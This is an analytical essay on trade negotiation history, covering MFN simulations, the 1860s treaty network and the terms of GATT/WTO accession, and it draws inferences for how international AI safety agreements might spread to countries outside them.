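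### The Uruguay Round without MFN

Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations*, simulated the Uruguay Round with and without the MFN rule. Their model of world trade in 1990 covers six economies (the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada), groups the rest of the world into five regions, and divides production into 49 sectors that trade across borders and 18 that do not. Buyers get each good from the country that can deliver it most cheaply, counting production, transport and the tariff. Industries also buy from one another, so a tariff on steel raises the cost of making cars. Bagwell and colleagues chose the model's costs and productivity levels so that its trade flows came close to the real ones.

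They then let countries bargain in pairs, all at the same time. Each pair chooses the tariffs that maximize

(A's gain)^z × (B's gain)^(1 − z)

where a gain is the rise in a country's real income compared with failing to agree, and z, a number between 0 and 1, is A's bargaining power. Each pair takes the tariffs of all the other pairs as given. The model's prediction is a set of tariffs that no pair wants to change.

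In the version with MFN, countries also follow the principal supplier rule and may not raise any tariff above its 1990 level. Two countries can therefore bargain only if each is the main supplier of something to the other. Seven pairs qualify in the model, involving all six economies except Canada. Their talks cover 151 tariffs and 55 percent of world trade in industrial goods. Bagwell and colleagues estimated bargaining power by fitting the model to the real tariff cuts between 1990 and 2000. The real cuts averaged 2.5 percentage points and the model's 2.9, but the model predicted individual tariffs much less accurately.

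With MFN, the round raised world income by 0.06 percent. The best possible tariffs on the same goods would have raised it by 0.34 percent, so the negotiators achieved a little under a fifth of the available gain. Canada and the five regions made no concessions in the model and still received 35 percent of the gains. Both income figures are small partly because, by the same estimates, earlier GATT rounds had already secured about 60 percent of the possible gains on these tariffs.

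Without MFN, discriminatory bargaining left world income 0.02 percent below its 1990 level, slightly worse than no bargaining.

The countries had cut their tariffs too much. Weighted by trade, their average tariff fell by 130 percent, compared with 20 percent under MFN. A fall of more than 100 percent turns a tariff into a subsidy, with governments paying to import from their partners. This is wasteful when someone else could supply the goods more cheaply. Bagwell and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the difference between the two simulations to excessive cuts, and the rest to countries charging their bargaining partners different rates. Governments seldom subsidize imports openly, but they could achieve something similar by loosening other restrictions on a partner's goods.

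Each pair would still choose to discriminate, because part of its gain comes at outsiders' expense. Suppose the United States further cuts the tariffs it negotiates with the European Union, by enough to lose one unit of income. Under MFN, the European Union gains 0.59 units and third countries gain 0.98. In the version without MFN, the European Union gains 0.76 and third countries lose 0.44.

The table below shows the percentage change in each country's income from 1990. The middle column is the sum of the changes that each discriminatory deal would bring if no other pair of countries bargained.

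| | With MFN | Without MFN, each deal on its own | Without MFN, all deals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| European Union | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Japan | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| South Korea | +0.17 | +0.59 | +0.15 or +0.27 (the paper gives both) |
| Australia | +0.06 | +0.08 | −1.7 |
| Canada | +0.02 | no deals | −0.49 |
| World | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

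A government that looked only at its own deals would see little reason to keep MFN. Australia, for example, would expect to gain slightly more from its own deals without it. But a discriminatory deal between the United States and Japan would by itself cost Australia 0.39 percent of its income, and one between the European Union and Japan would cost it 0.24 percent. Australia can't stop those deals by declining to make its own. Each deal also gives other pairs of countries a reason to cut tariffs further to win back lost sales.

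Japan and the European Union gain without MFN even after every country has bargained. Which countries gain is uncertain, though, because the estimates of bargaining power are imprecise. When Bagwell and colleagues gave every country equal power, Japan lost 0.24 percent, while the United States and Australia gained. World income fell in both versions, by 0.07 percent with equal power.

The governments in the model care only about national income, not about which industries or regions win and lose. The model leaves out agricultural tariffs, services and intellectual property, treats broad groups of goods as single products, and does not require countries to balance their concessions. The most important limitation for the question of spread is that outsiders have no way to respond. Only the original seven pairs may bargain, so Canada can't seek a deal even though it loses half a percent of its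 income. The simulation gives a rough idea of how much outsiders would gain from getting in, but it can't show whether they would succeed.

### When a later deal devalues an earlier one

A country that has made one deal can be an outsider to the next. Belmark secured a 12 percent duty on its bicycles in Arden by halving its own duty on Arden's cloth. Suppose that a year later Arden grants Corland's bicycles an 8 percent duty in return for a concession on glassware. Arden has kept its promise to Belmark, but Belmark's bicycles now cost more than Corland's. Economists call this bilateral opportunism, in which two parties make a new deal that harms someone who made concessions for an earlier one.

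If Belmark expects this, it will offer less in the first place. Schwartz and Sykes argued in 1997 that the main benefit of the MFN rule is that it protects concessions against this kind of erosion. Bagwell and Staiger, in *Multilateral trade negotiations, bilateral opportunism and the rules of GATT/WTO*, examined whether the protection is complete. In their model, a home country trades with two foreign countries that do not trade with each other. Without rules, the home country and one partner can always find a deal that benefits both and harms the other partner, even if the existing tariffs are efficient.

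MFN alone does not protect the absent country. If Arden and Corland lower their duties on each other's goods, Belmark also gets the lower bicycle duty but pays more for Arden's cloth, and the loss may outweigh the gain. Strict reciprocity would make the two effects cancel, just as it would remove a free rider's gain. Bagwell and Staiger prove that MFN and reciprocity together protect the absent country and that neither is enough alone.

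The GATT also lets a member complain about an action that breaks no rule but takes away the value of a concession. The member must show that it negotiated the concession, that the other government later reduced its access to the market, and that it could not reasonably have expected this. The United States brought such a complaint over tariff preferences the European Community gave to citrus products from some Mediterranean countries. The European Community brought one over parts of a semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan.

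The order in which countries bargain can distort their deals in two ways, which Bagwell and Staiger call "backward stealing" and "forward manipulation". In backward stealing, the parties to a later deal take value from an earlier partner. A government that fears this may hold back its concessions or wait. In forward manipulation, the early partners shape their deal to weaken the position of a country that bargains later, which gives them a reason to rush.

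An AI safety commitment could raise the same problem, though this is an inference. Suppose a company lets a government test its models before release in return for preferred access to public contracts. If the government later gives a rival the same access to contracts for a weaker promise, the first company has given up more for the same benefit, and other companies may learn to wait for easier terms. A clause that gave early signers any better terms the government offered later would protect them, much as MFN protects Belmark. It could also discourage the government from offering easier terms to win over a reluctant company.

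### The treaties of the 1860s

In nineteenth-century Europe, outsiders were free to respond. Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier commercial treaty in 1860, and European governments concluded 56 similar treaties over the next 15 years. According to Lampe's *Explaining nineteenth-century bilateralism*, these treaties opened trade to an extent that the world did not match until the end of the GATT's Tokyo Round in 1979.

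The treaties combined lower tariffs with an unconditional MFN clause, which protected each signatory from the simplest kind of bilateral opportunism. A country with no treaty could face a higher duty than its competitors. Each treaty therefore gave outsiders a reason to seek equal treatment, and each outsider that signed left the rest at a greater disadvantage, a process the political scientist David Lazer called a "free trade epidemic".

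The economist Richard Baldwin's domino theory of regionalism, developed in the 1990s, describes a similar process for modern trade blocs. Each country outside a bloc has exporters who would profit from joining and a lobby that opposes joining for reasons other than trade. At first the two sides are in balance. Then something makes trade inside the bloc cheaper, and exporters outside it lose more than before.

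Suppose a bloc has two members, and an outsider's exporters lose $1 million a year for each member while their country stays out. They will spend up to their total loss on lobbying to join. Opponents will spend up to $3 million to keep Corland out, $5 million for Dunmere, and $9 million for a fifth country, Elmstad. Nobody joins, because each outsider's exporters lose only $2 million, which is less than opponents will spend.

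The two members then agree on common product standards, and the cost of staying out doubles to $2 million per member. Corland's exporters now lose $4 million, so they outspend their opponents and get their government to join. With three members, Dunmere's exporters lose $6 million and Dunmere joins too, which it would not have done if Corland had stayed out. Elmstad's exporters now lose $8 million, but the opposition will spend more than that, so the bloc stops at four members.

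If the bloc refuses new members, Baldwin expects the excluded countries to make agreements among themselves. Lampe treats each treaty of the 1860s as a closed club of two. No other country could join the Anglo-French treaty, but a third country could sign one treaty with France and another with Britain. Latecomers had less to bargain over. When Switzerland opened talks with France, the French foreign minister said that France would pass on the concessions already given to Britain and Belgium and would negotiate only over other goods.

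### Was it fear of exclusion?

Lampe tested the domino theory against other explanations, using 77 pairs of European countries from 1857 to 1875. A pair was more likely to sign a treaty if the two countries were close together, similar in economic size, and different in how much farmland they had per worker. Pairs with less autocratic governments were also more likely to sign, as were those with high existing tariffs, presumably because they had more to gain from removing them. As the domino theory predicts, a treaty was also more likely if one of the countries already bought a large share of its imports from other treaty partners, since exporters to that country then faced more rivals who paid the lower duty.

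Fear of exclusion was probably not the main reason countries signed. Economic conditions accounted for 35 percent of the explanatory power of Lampe's preferred model, domestic politics for 24 percent, and existing treaties for 15 percent. The rest came mainly from the passage of time, which could reflect more contagion or something else, such as the spread of railways. The full model explains only a modest part of which countries signed and when. A country with many treaties may also just have been eager to sign them, which would produce the same pattern even if its partners did not fear exclusion.

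Governments may instead have followed a fashion. Accominotti and Flandreau, in *Does Bilateralism Promote Trade?*, found that the treaties did not increase trade and came at the end of a period in which countries had been opening their markets unilaterally. In a passage that Lampe quotes, they suggest that liberalization was "the cool thing to do" and that politicians talked about it a lot while changing little. Some treaties fit this description. According to a Swiss account from 1892, Switzerland signed a commercial treaty with Japan in 1864 "following the fashion at that time".

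Lampe replies that the treaties dealt with particular goods and increased trade in those goods, so a test of total trade could miss their effect. Timini (2023), in *Revisiting the 'Cobden-Chevalier network' trade and welfare effects*, accounted for domestic sales as well as international trade and also found large positive effects on trade. These findings make it hard to dismiss the treaties as empty gestures. But they do not settle why governments signed them, because governments may have been following a fashion even if the treaties were useful.

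The network stopped growing at the edges of Europe. Distance reduced both the gains from a treaty and the losses from being left out, and the United States signed no such treaty between 1857 and 1875. After 1865, more and more treaties contained only an MFN clause and no new tariff cuts. With most of Europe now entitled to any new cut, governments had more reason to free ride. After 1875 the network survived but made no further progress toward free trade.

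Exclusion thus helped persuade countries to join, but free riding then kept them from going further. This is only one case, and it concerns tariffs, but if an AI agreement followed the same course, my guess is that states might join to avoid losing benefits that its members could withhold, and then resist any stricter limit.

### Bilateral deals since 2025

The United States has returned to bargaining country by country. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced higher tariffs on most trading partners, then suspended many of the increases for 90 days to negotiate. White House trade adviser Peter Navarro predicted "90 deals in 90 days". PBS News' *Trump's tariff blitz produces few trade deals but lots of uncertainty* (2025) reported two deals by the end of that period.

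The administration announced more than 20 trade deals in 2025. Richard Baldwin, who proposed the domino theory, reports in *Before You Read the China Deal, Check the 2025 Trumpian Trade Deals* (2026) that the parties never finished several of them and that others never materialized. Most of the partners received a smaller share of American exports in July 2026 than a year earlier. Exports depend on much besides trade deals, but these figures give outsiders little reason to fear missing out.

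The deals are also weak evidence for the domino theory. In the 1860s governments lowered tariffs for countries that signed. In 2025 Washington raised tariffs first and then offered relief, so a country had a reason to sign even if none of its competitors did.

The bargaining has also not produced stable terms. In July 2026 the United States imposed new tariffs after investigations into forced labor, and AS/COA's *How Do New Section 301 Tariffs Impact Latin America?* counted 19 countries in the Americas among those affected. In September, the United States and China each listed about $30 billion worth of goods for tariff cuts, including American hair products and Chinese toys, according to Scripps News' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026). Two months later Washington announced tariffs on 14 trading partners it accused of excess industrial capacity,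 and China faced the highest rates. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) lists Japan, India and South Korea among the 14. Japan and South Korea had both announced deals with Washington in 2025, and the value of those deals now depends partly on how the new rates compare with the agreed ones.

American officials now reject unconditional MFN, which their predecessors adopted in 1923. At a meeting of G20 trade ministers in Milwaukee around the start of October 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called for its reform. IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rule fails to promote reciprocity and "can actually create free riders". He also objected that it would require the United States to treat Britain and China the same, and argued that other WTO members were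 already departing from it in practice.

The 2021 simulation supports the complaint about free riders but not the proposed remedy, since the world did worse without MFN. But it is a poor guide to current American policy because countries in the simulation could only lower their tariffs. Another exercise in the study is closer to the present situation. When Bagwell and colleagues let each country raise its negotiated tariffs to the level that suited it best, with MFN still in force, the average American tariff rose from 4.5 to 17.5 percent. Every country lost, and world income fell by 0.5 percent, a much larger loss than the one from discriminatory tariff cuts.

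WTO members are discussing reform, but they have not agreed on what should happen to MFN. The talks cover decision-making, foundational issues, development, and a level playing field. At a meeting on October 23, members welcomed a shift toward more substantive discussions, according to the WTO (2026). Four days later, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as having produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement.

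WTO members also disagree about deals among only some of them. At a meeting on October 5 and 6, the United States criticized Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the deposit of one such deal, an agreement on electronic commerce. The European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

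On November 30, Okonjo-Iweala told WTO members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Their ministers next meet in 2028.

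## What did late joiners pay to enter the GATT and the WTO?

Suppose Elmstad has never belonged to the GATT. It sells Arden $1 million of bicycles a year and pays the old 22 percent duty on them. If it joins, the duty falls to the 12 percent that Belmark negotiated, which saves $100,000 a year. Elmstad also receives every other tariff cut members have made since 1947. It gave nothing in return for these cuts, so the members want concessions from it before admitting it.

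Members asked much more of some applicants than of others. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) points out that some governments joined within days and lowered no trade barriers, while others negotiated for more than a decade and had to open their markets considerably.

### Negotiated entry

Under Article XXXIII of the GATT, a government could join "on terms to be agreed" with the members. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf 2017) notes that the treaty set no specific economic or political conditions, so members could be lenient with one applicant and strict with another.

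The WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession*, a chapter of its legal guide to the GATT, describes the procedure as it stood in the early 1990s. The applicant submitted a memorandum on its trade policies and answered members' questions in writing. A working party, open to any interested member, examined those policies and drafted the terms of entry. Meanwhile, members that wanted better access to the applicant's market each negotiated tariffs with it separately. The working party then sent all members its report, a draft accession protocol and a schedule of the applicant's tariff promises, and two-thirds of the members had to approve.

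The WTO kept this procedure in Article XII of its founding agreement, including the two-thirds rule. In practice, its members decide by consensus both in the working party and at the final stage, according to the US government's guide *WTO Accessions*, so one objection can stop an application.

In an accession the applicant makes nearly all the concessions, whereas in an ordinary tariff round both sides make them. Existing members have little reason to offer new tariff cuts, because the MFN rule will extend their earlier cuts to the applicant once it joins. The applicant's main bargaining power is its ability to stay out.

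### The route for former colonies

Colonial powers had often accepted the GATT on behalf of their colonies. Article XXVI:5(c) let such a colony become a member in its own right once it controlled its own trade policy and the colonial power declared that it did. Entry was automatic, and from 1963 the head of the GATT secretariat certified that the country met the conditions. By January 1995, 63 of the GATT's 128 members had entered this way, according to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*.

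These countries took over the terms that the colonial power had accepted for them, and the other members could not ask for more. The new states could also postpone deciding whether to join, and at first the members agreed to keep applying the GATT to them for a limited time. So many states asked for extensions that in 1967 the members dropped the time limit. A state that had not yet decided was supposed to follow the main trade rules, but it did not have to report its import restrictions or contribute to the budget. In return, it gave up the GATT's help in disputes, and each member could decide whether to keep giving it GATT treatment.

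The route closed when the WTO replaced the GATT. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, count 18 countries that used it between 1990 and 1994, and suggest that many hurried to join because entry would soon require far more reform. Algeria and Cambodia did not use it because they were reluctant to ask France to sponsor them. Cambodia later had to negotiate its entry, and joined the WTO in 2004.

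### Japan and the right to refuse

The 1947 text required a unanimous vote to admit a new member. Early in 1948 the members replaced unanimity with the two-thirds rule, which meant a majority could force a government into a trade agreement with a country it did not want as a partner. The members therefore added Article XXXV, which let either a member or a newcomer refuse to apply the GATT to the other.

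A government could refuse an applicant only at the moment of entry, and only if the two had not already begun tariff negotiations with each other. The members ruled in 1949 that negotiations began at the first scheduled meeting where the two exchanged lists of offers.

Japan applied to join the GATT in 1952. Other members feared a flood of Japanese manufactured goods, and the Japanese government was reluctant to open its own market. According to Davis and Wilf, the United States negotiated with other members on behalf of Japan, its ally, and offered better access to the American market to those that made concessions to Japan. Japan joined in 1955 after making few concessions itself.

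However, 14 of the 33 members, including Britain, France, Australia and India, refused to apply the agreement to Japan, according to the WTO's *Article XXXV Non-Application of the Agreement Between Particular Contracting Parties*. These 14 accounted for about half of all members' trade, according to figures in an annex to the GATT. Japan needed 22 votes to join and only 19 members had not refused, so at least three of the 14 must have voted to admit Japan while denying it the benefits of membership.

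Japan had conceded little to enter the GATT but received only part of what members normally got. Brazil withdrew its refusal to apply the GATT to Japan in 1957, Britain began to withdraw its refusal in 1963, and France followed in 1964. By the end of 1964, 11 of the 14 countries had withdrawn their refusals, but South Africa waited until 1985. Former British and French colonies inherited the refusals along with their membership unless they renounced them. Mali kept its refusal until 1993, and Botswana and Lesotho still had theirs in May 1995.

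In March 1994 the members decided that a government could negotiate with an applicant and still refuse it. Tang and Wei suggest that this gave existing members more bargaining power, since they could now seek concessions while keeping the threat of refusal. The United States used the new right against the Kyrgyz Republic, Mongolia and Georgia after talks with each.

### The single undertaking

The switch to the WTO also added obligations for countries already in the GATT. The Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979, had produced separate agreements on matters such as subsidies, antidumping duties, technical standards and government purchasing, and each government chose which ones to sign. Only Haiti and Liberia ever accepted the GATT itself definitively, and Liberia soon withdrew. The other members applied it "provisionally", which let them keep older laws that conflicted with many of its rules.

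Negotiators in the Uruguay Round treated the results as a single undertaking, which each government had to accept or reject as a whole. Article II:2 of the 1994 agreement establishing the WTO makes the main agreements on goods, services, intellectual property, dispute settlement and reviews of national trade policy binding on every member. Only a few agreements, including the one on government purchasing, remained optional.

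In December 1994 the GATT's members agreed that the treaty would stop applying one year after the WTO came into being. A government that stayed out of the WTO because it disliked the new intellectual property rules would then lose its claim under the GATT to the other members' tariff rates.

The single undertaking thus spread obligations to governments that might have rejected them if offered separately. It relied on market access, a benefit that members could deny to outsiders and that most governments were unwilling to lose. This suggests that an AI agreement could use the same method only if its members could withhold something comparably valuable.

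### China, 1986 to 2001

China applied in 1986, and the members set up a working party. According to Davis and Wilf, the early talks advanced quickly and called for only moderate reforms within a state-controlled economy. The members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. When the talks reopened in 1992, the members wanted much larger changes to China's trade and regulatory policies.

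That year they also considered an application from Taiwan, which the GATT called Chinese Taipei. Many members accepted Beijing's view that Taiwan should not enter before China, so the members set up a separate working party for Taiwan on the understanding that they would approve China's protocol first. In November 1994, with an unusually large number of applications pending, the chairman of the GATT Council issued guidelines that ruled out lowering the standards for entry. China was still negotiating when the WTO opened two months later, so it had to accept the whole WTO package.

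China then reached bilateral deals on access to its market, including one with the United States in November 1999 and one with the European Union in May 2000. Mexico was the last working party member to sign, in September 2001, and China joined that December. Tang and Wei think Mexico largely determined when China could join.

The strictest terms from such bilateral talks apply to all members, as the German foundation FES (2009) explains in a fact sheet on accession. Suppose China had promised the United States a 10 percent duty on a certain machine and the European Union 7 percent. China's schedule would list the 7 percent rate, which would also apply to American and Mexican machines. If the United States alone had negotiated over a certain chemical, European firms would still get the terms it obtained. China therefore had to concede more in total than it had promised to any one partner.

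This let existing members free ride on one another's bargaining, since a country that sold China a few machines could leave it to the United States or the European Union to negotiate the tariff on them. The free riding probably did little to ease the terms China had to accept. As in Ludema and Mayda's model, the largest exporters had enough at stake to bargain even though others would share the benefit. An applicant whose imports came from many small suppliers might face easier terms, though this is an inference.

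Small members still had a reason to negotiate for benefits they would not get through the MFN rule. Mexico, for example, got China to agree that Mexico could keep its existing antidumping duties on Chinese goods for six years, even where they conflicted with WTO rules.

China's protocol also denied it part of the equal treatment that members normally enjoy. For 12 years, other members could restrict imports from China alone if a surge of those imports disrupted their markets. For 15 years, they could, under certain conditions, disregard Chinese prices and costs when they calculated antidumping duties.

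Tang and Wei counted 147 policy commitments in the working party's report on China, compared with a median of 27 for the 15 countries they studied that had joined the WTO since 1995. Some, such as promises to publish rules and let courts review official decisions, concerned Chinese law more than trade. They counted trivial and major promises equally, but the commitments were legally binding. In 2004 the United States complained that China taxed foreign computer chips more heavily than domestic ones, and China agreed to stop giving tax rebates to its own producers.

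The delay itself probably reduced China's trade. Davis and Wilf calculate that if China had joined in 1989, its trade might have been more than twice as large by 2001. They base this on another study's estimate of how much membership raises trade, an effect economists still dispute. They also assume that China would have gained as much from the easier terms of 1989, which required less reform.

### Georgia's hold over Russia

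Russia applied in 1993 and joined in August 2012. Its working party grew to about 50 members, any of which could object. Davis and Wilf cite research showing that the United States delayed Russia's entry over a series of security conflicts.

The last obstacle to Russia's entry was Georgia, a WTO member since 2000 with an economy less than a hundredth the size of Russia's. Georgia withdrew its consent in 2006, after Russia banned imports of its wine and mineral water, and the two countries fought a war in 2008. Georgia wanted oversight of goods crossing between Russia and two breakaway regions that Russia supported, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. In November 2011, with Switzerland mediating, the two governments agreed to have a private company monitor this trade, and Georgia then let Russia's application go ahead.

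In 1955 a single opponent could withhold its own concessions from Japan but could not keep Japan out. The consensus rule gave Georgia the power to block Russia's entry, and Georgia used it to settle a territorial dispute that had little to do with how open Russia's markets were. If an AI agreement admitted members by consensus, a small member could presumably delay the entry of a state whose restraint all the others wanted.

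### Who joined early, and who got easy terms?

Davis and Wilf argue that political ties explain membership better than trade does. Members wanted to reward countries with similar foreign policies, and those countries had less to fear from depending on trade with the members.

To test this, Davis and Wilf followed countries from 1948, or from independence if that came later, until 2014, and looked at which of the remaining outsiders applied each year. Their main analysis covers up to 144 countries. They measured political alignment by how democratic a country was, how closely its United Nations votes matched American ones, and how many of its allies were already members.

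All three measures were associated with earlier applications. Voting similarity to the United States had a large effect. Davis and Wilf compared a country a quarter of the way up the similarity scale, such as Bulgaria in the early 1980s, with one three-quarters of the way up, such as Bolivia during much of the Cold War. The more similar country was 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility, and the gap eventually reached 32 points. The share of a country's trade with members made no consistent difference.

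Among 80 countries that had to negotiate their entry, those that voted more like the United States also finished sooner. So did more democratic countries, though the evidence for this was weaker. The number of allies had no clear effect, but the comparison leaves out many of the members' allies, which had joined as founders or former colonies without having to negotiate.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that data of this kind can't prove that political alignment caused earlier entry. Governments that vote with Washington may also share its views on economic policy, which figures on trade volumes would not fully capture. Individual cases make the political explanation more convincing, because members sometimes admitted friendly countries whose economic policies they disliked:

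- **South Korea** had high tariffs and subsidized its exports. The head of the GATT secretariat had told the government in 1963 that members would expect it to reduce or fix only a few duties, as a gesture. It applied in 1966 and joined the next year, after three working party meetings and after the United States had dropped its demands on cars.
- **Poland** joined in 1967 with a centrally planned economy. Instead of making the usual tariff promises, it undertook to increase its imports from members every year. The United States had been courting Poland since the 1950s in the hope of loosening its ties to the Soviet Union.
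- **Iran** applied in 1996, after several years of economic reform. The United States would not let a working party form until 2005, when Western governments wanted to encourage Iran in talks about its nuclear program.

Krzysztof Pelc's *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) gives more weight to commerce. Pelc compared the concessions of 18 recent entrants product by product, accounting for the tariff each charged before joining. Countries with more valuable markets had to open them further. A large market gives a country leverage in an ordinary negotiating round, but in an accession it mainly gives existing members' exporters more to ask for.

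Middle-income countries got the harshest terms. Members demanded less of the poorest applicants, and the richest had more skilled negotiators. Pelc also found that democracies opened their markets more overall but resisted more strongly in key industries.

These findings are compatible, because Davis and Wilf mainly explain when countries joined and Pelc explains what they conceded. Politics may decide whether members want a country to join, even though their exporters decide much of what it concedes. Davis and Wilf did find that applicants closer to the United States tended to cut tariffs less and make fewer commitments. But this correlation did not control for other differences between the countries, so Pelc's product-level evidence on the terms is stronger.

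### Did demanding terms hurt the newcomers?

A tariff cut is a concession in a negotiation, but it can also benefit the country that makes it. To test whether strict entry terms helped newcomers, Tang and Wei compared developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with other developing countries, looking at growth before and after entry. As a second comparison, they used former colonies that joined automatically, without having to promise extensive reforms.

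Only the countries that had to negotiate clearly gained. Of these, 18 out of 25 grew faster after joining than before, compared with 8 of the 17 former colonies with data. In the second year after entry, the former colonies' growth was 0.8 percentage points higher than before, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Tang and Wei estimate that, for the countries that negotiated, joining made their economies about 20 percent larger. Among countries that joined after 1995, making more commitments helped most where regulation and the rule of law were weak, which suggests that outside obligations partly made up for poor government at home.

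Tang and Wei looked separately at the years after application and the years around entry, which were often far apart, because governments that were already reforming may have been more likely to apply. Growth rose for a while after countries applied, faded, and then rose again as they joined. The second rise is hard to explain by an existing desire for reform alone.

The 20 percent figure is still uncertain. Fourteen of the 25 countries were moving away from communism, and many of them were signing agreements with the European Union in the same years. For the other 11, the rise in growth was statistically clear only in the first two years after entry. The evidence supports the view that strict terms helped newcomers, but it is too weak to estimate precisely how much.

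### When waiting raised the price

Some countries that waited to join did not face harsher entry terms. South Korea took part in the Torquay talks in 1950, but war interrupted its first attempt to join. It still got lenient terms 17 years later. Mali became independent in 1960 and joined in 1993 without negotiating. It could still join this way after more than three decades, and the members gave it little reason to do so sooner.

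Applicants faced tougher demands when political relations or the rules changed. Demands on China increased after 1989, and again once the WTO required every member to accept the full package of agreements. Former colonies that missed the 1994 deadline lost automatic entry and had to go through a full negotiation. A country's economic growth could also lead members to demand more. China's trade rose from 25 percent of its national income in 1986 to 43 percent in 2001, and if Pelc is right, a more valuable market gave members' exporters more reason to press for concessions.

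A simple comparison of early and late joiners would exaggerate the effect of delay, because the countries that waited were different to begin with. Davis and Wilf describe WTO applicants as an extreme sample of laggards. Many had been communist or had poor relations with leading members, so they might have faced hard terms in earlier decades too.

Late applicants also waited longer to become members. For countries that joined the WTO between 1995 and 2001, the median time from application to membership was just under six years. *Increased Legalization or Politicalization?*, a later comparison of the GATT and the WTO, reports an average of ten years for WTO accessions.

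## What does an outsider gain or lose from an AI safety deal?

GATT members could demand concessions from latecomers because they could keep them on the old duties until they agreed. Outsiders get a tariff cut only if a legal rule extends it to them, but they benefit from a lower risk from AI without such a rule. If Arden and Belmark had the world's leading AI laboratories and agreed not to train a dangerous kind of model, people in Corland would be safer too, even if Arden wanted to exclude them.

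On risk, every AI deal therefore works like unconditional MFN, and the parties can't use the conditional rule that John Jay defended. They can bargain only with benefits they can withhold, such as chips, models, market access and test results. Applying this reasoning from tariffs to AI is an inference, but writers on AI governance have reached a similar view of safety through the theory of public goods.

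### Safety as a public good

In September 2024, AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* treats their statement as the first such consensus between leading scientists from East and West. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider the implication that companies and states may each spend too little on safety and rely on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a country may hesitate to adopt measures that slow its AI industry if it thinks other countries are not doing the same.

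Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety itself, which nobody can withhold, from the means of producing it. A government or company can withhold computing power, specialists and many safety tools, and may want to if these resources give it an advantage.

The damage from free riding depends on how countries' efforts combine. Sometimes the total matters, as when countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each country that stays out then makes the result a little worse. Sometimes safety depends on the least careful country, because a disease or a dangerous AI system can start there and spread. And sometimes a single success is enough. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to prove that a system is safe, every other laboratory can use it.

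Free riding in the strict sense is hardly possible when the least careful country decides the outcome, because its carelessness destroys the benefit it would have enjoyed. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI, sees superintelligence as such a case, because one reckless project outside the treaty could undo the protection that members' caution provides.

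A country may also gain enough from safety to provide it whatever others do. Economists call such countries a privileged group, a term Gowa and Kim applied to the five main traders in the GATT. If the United States tests its models because an accident would hurt Americans, free riders abroad do not stop the testing. Blomquist and colleagues caution that great powers acting separately may still push one another into a race. They add that calling safety a public good can make it sound like everyone's job and weaken the case that the few states and companies creating most of the risk should act first.

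### Six kinds of commitment

The table below applies these ideas to six kinds of commitment. The predictions are inferences, and they assume that the parties keep their promises.

| Commitment by two parties | Outsider's exposure to risk | Outsider's competitive position | Outsider's access | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Slightly lower | Unchanged | No warnings unless the parties pass them on | Indifference, or spread at low cost |
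| Norm of use, such as human control of nuclear launch | Lower | Almost unchanged | Unchanged | Spread among states that could break the norm, indifference elsewhere |
| Testing and release standards | Lower where people use the parties' models | Better, because the parties' companies bear the cost | At risk if the parties bar untested models | Spread if market access depends on testing, otherwise free riding |
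| Limits on training or deployment | Lower, unless an outsider builds the same models | Better for states with strong laboratories | The parties' best models come later or never | Free riding by strong AI states, indifference among weak ones |
| Published safety research | Lower | Slightly better, because the research is free | Full | Wide use of the results, free riding on the cost |
| Exclusive access to chips, models or test results | Higher if the outsider needs them for defense | Worse | Lost | Pressure to join or to find a substitute |

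Outsiders give up the least when a deal sets a norm of use. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they have nothing to promise, though a nuclear war started by a machine's error could harm them badly. A nuclear-armed outsider that never meant to automate the decision can make the same promise without giving anything up. Such a norm can therefore spread easily, but its spread may do little to change how countries behave.

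Incident warnings are more useful for bargaining because the parties can withhold them from outsiders. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) proposes that trade agreements oblige each side to report AI safety incidents and model failures that could cross borders. If Corland's banks run on the same model as Arden's, Corland would want those warnings and could offer its own in return. Arden would gain from admitting Corland, since more members would report more incidents.

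Testing standards raise costs for the parties' own companies. The MIRI team expects less careful companies elsewhere to undercut them, and the companies that lose business to lobby their governments against joining. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with looser rules. But if Arden and Belmark allow only models that pass the tests into their markets, a Corland company's models have to pass to be sold there, even if Corland's government does nothing.

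Trade law might also extend a testing standard to countries outside the deal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favoritism. If an international body adopted a test that two countries had developed together, other countries might have to accept it without having negotiated over it. It is uncertain how far the agreement would cover tests of AI models. Bucknall and colleagues add that states and companies have often used standard-setting to favor their own industries.

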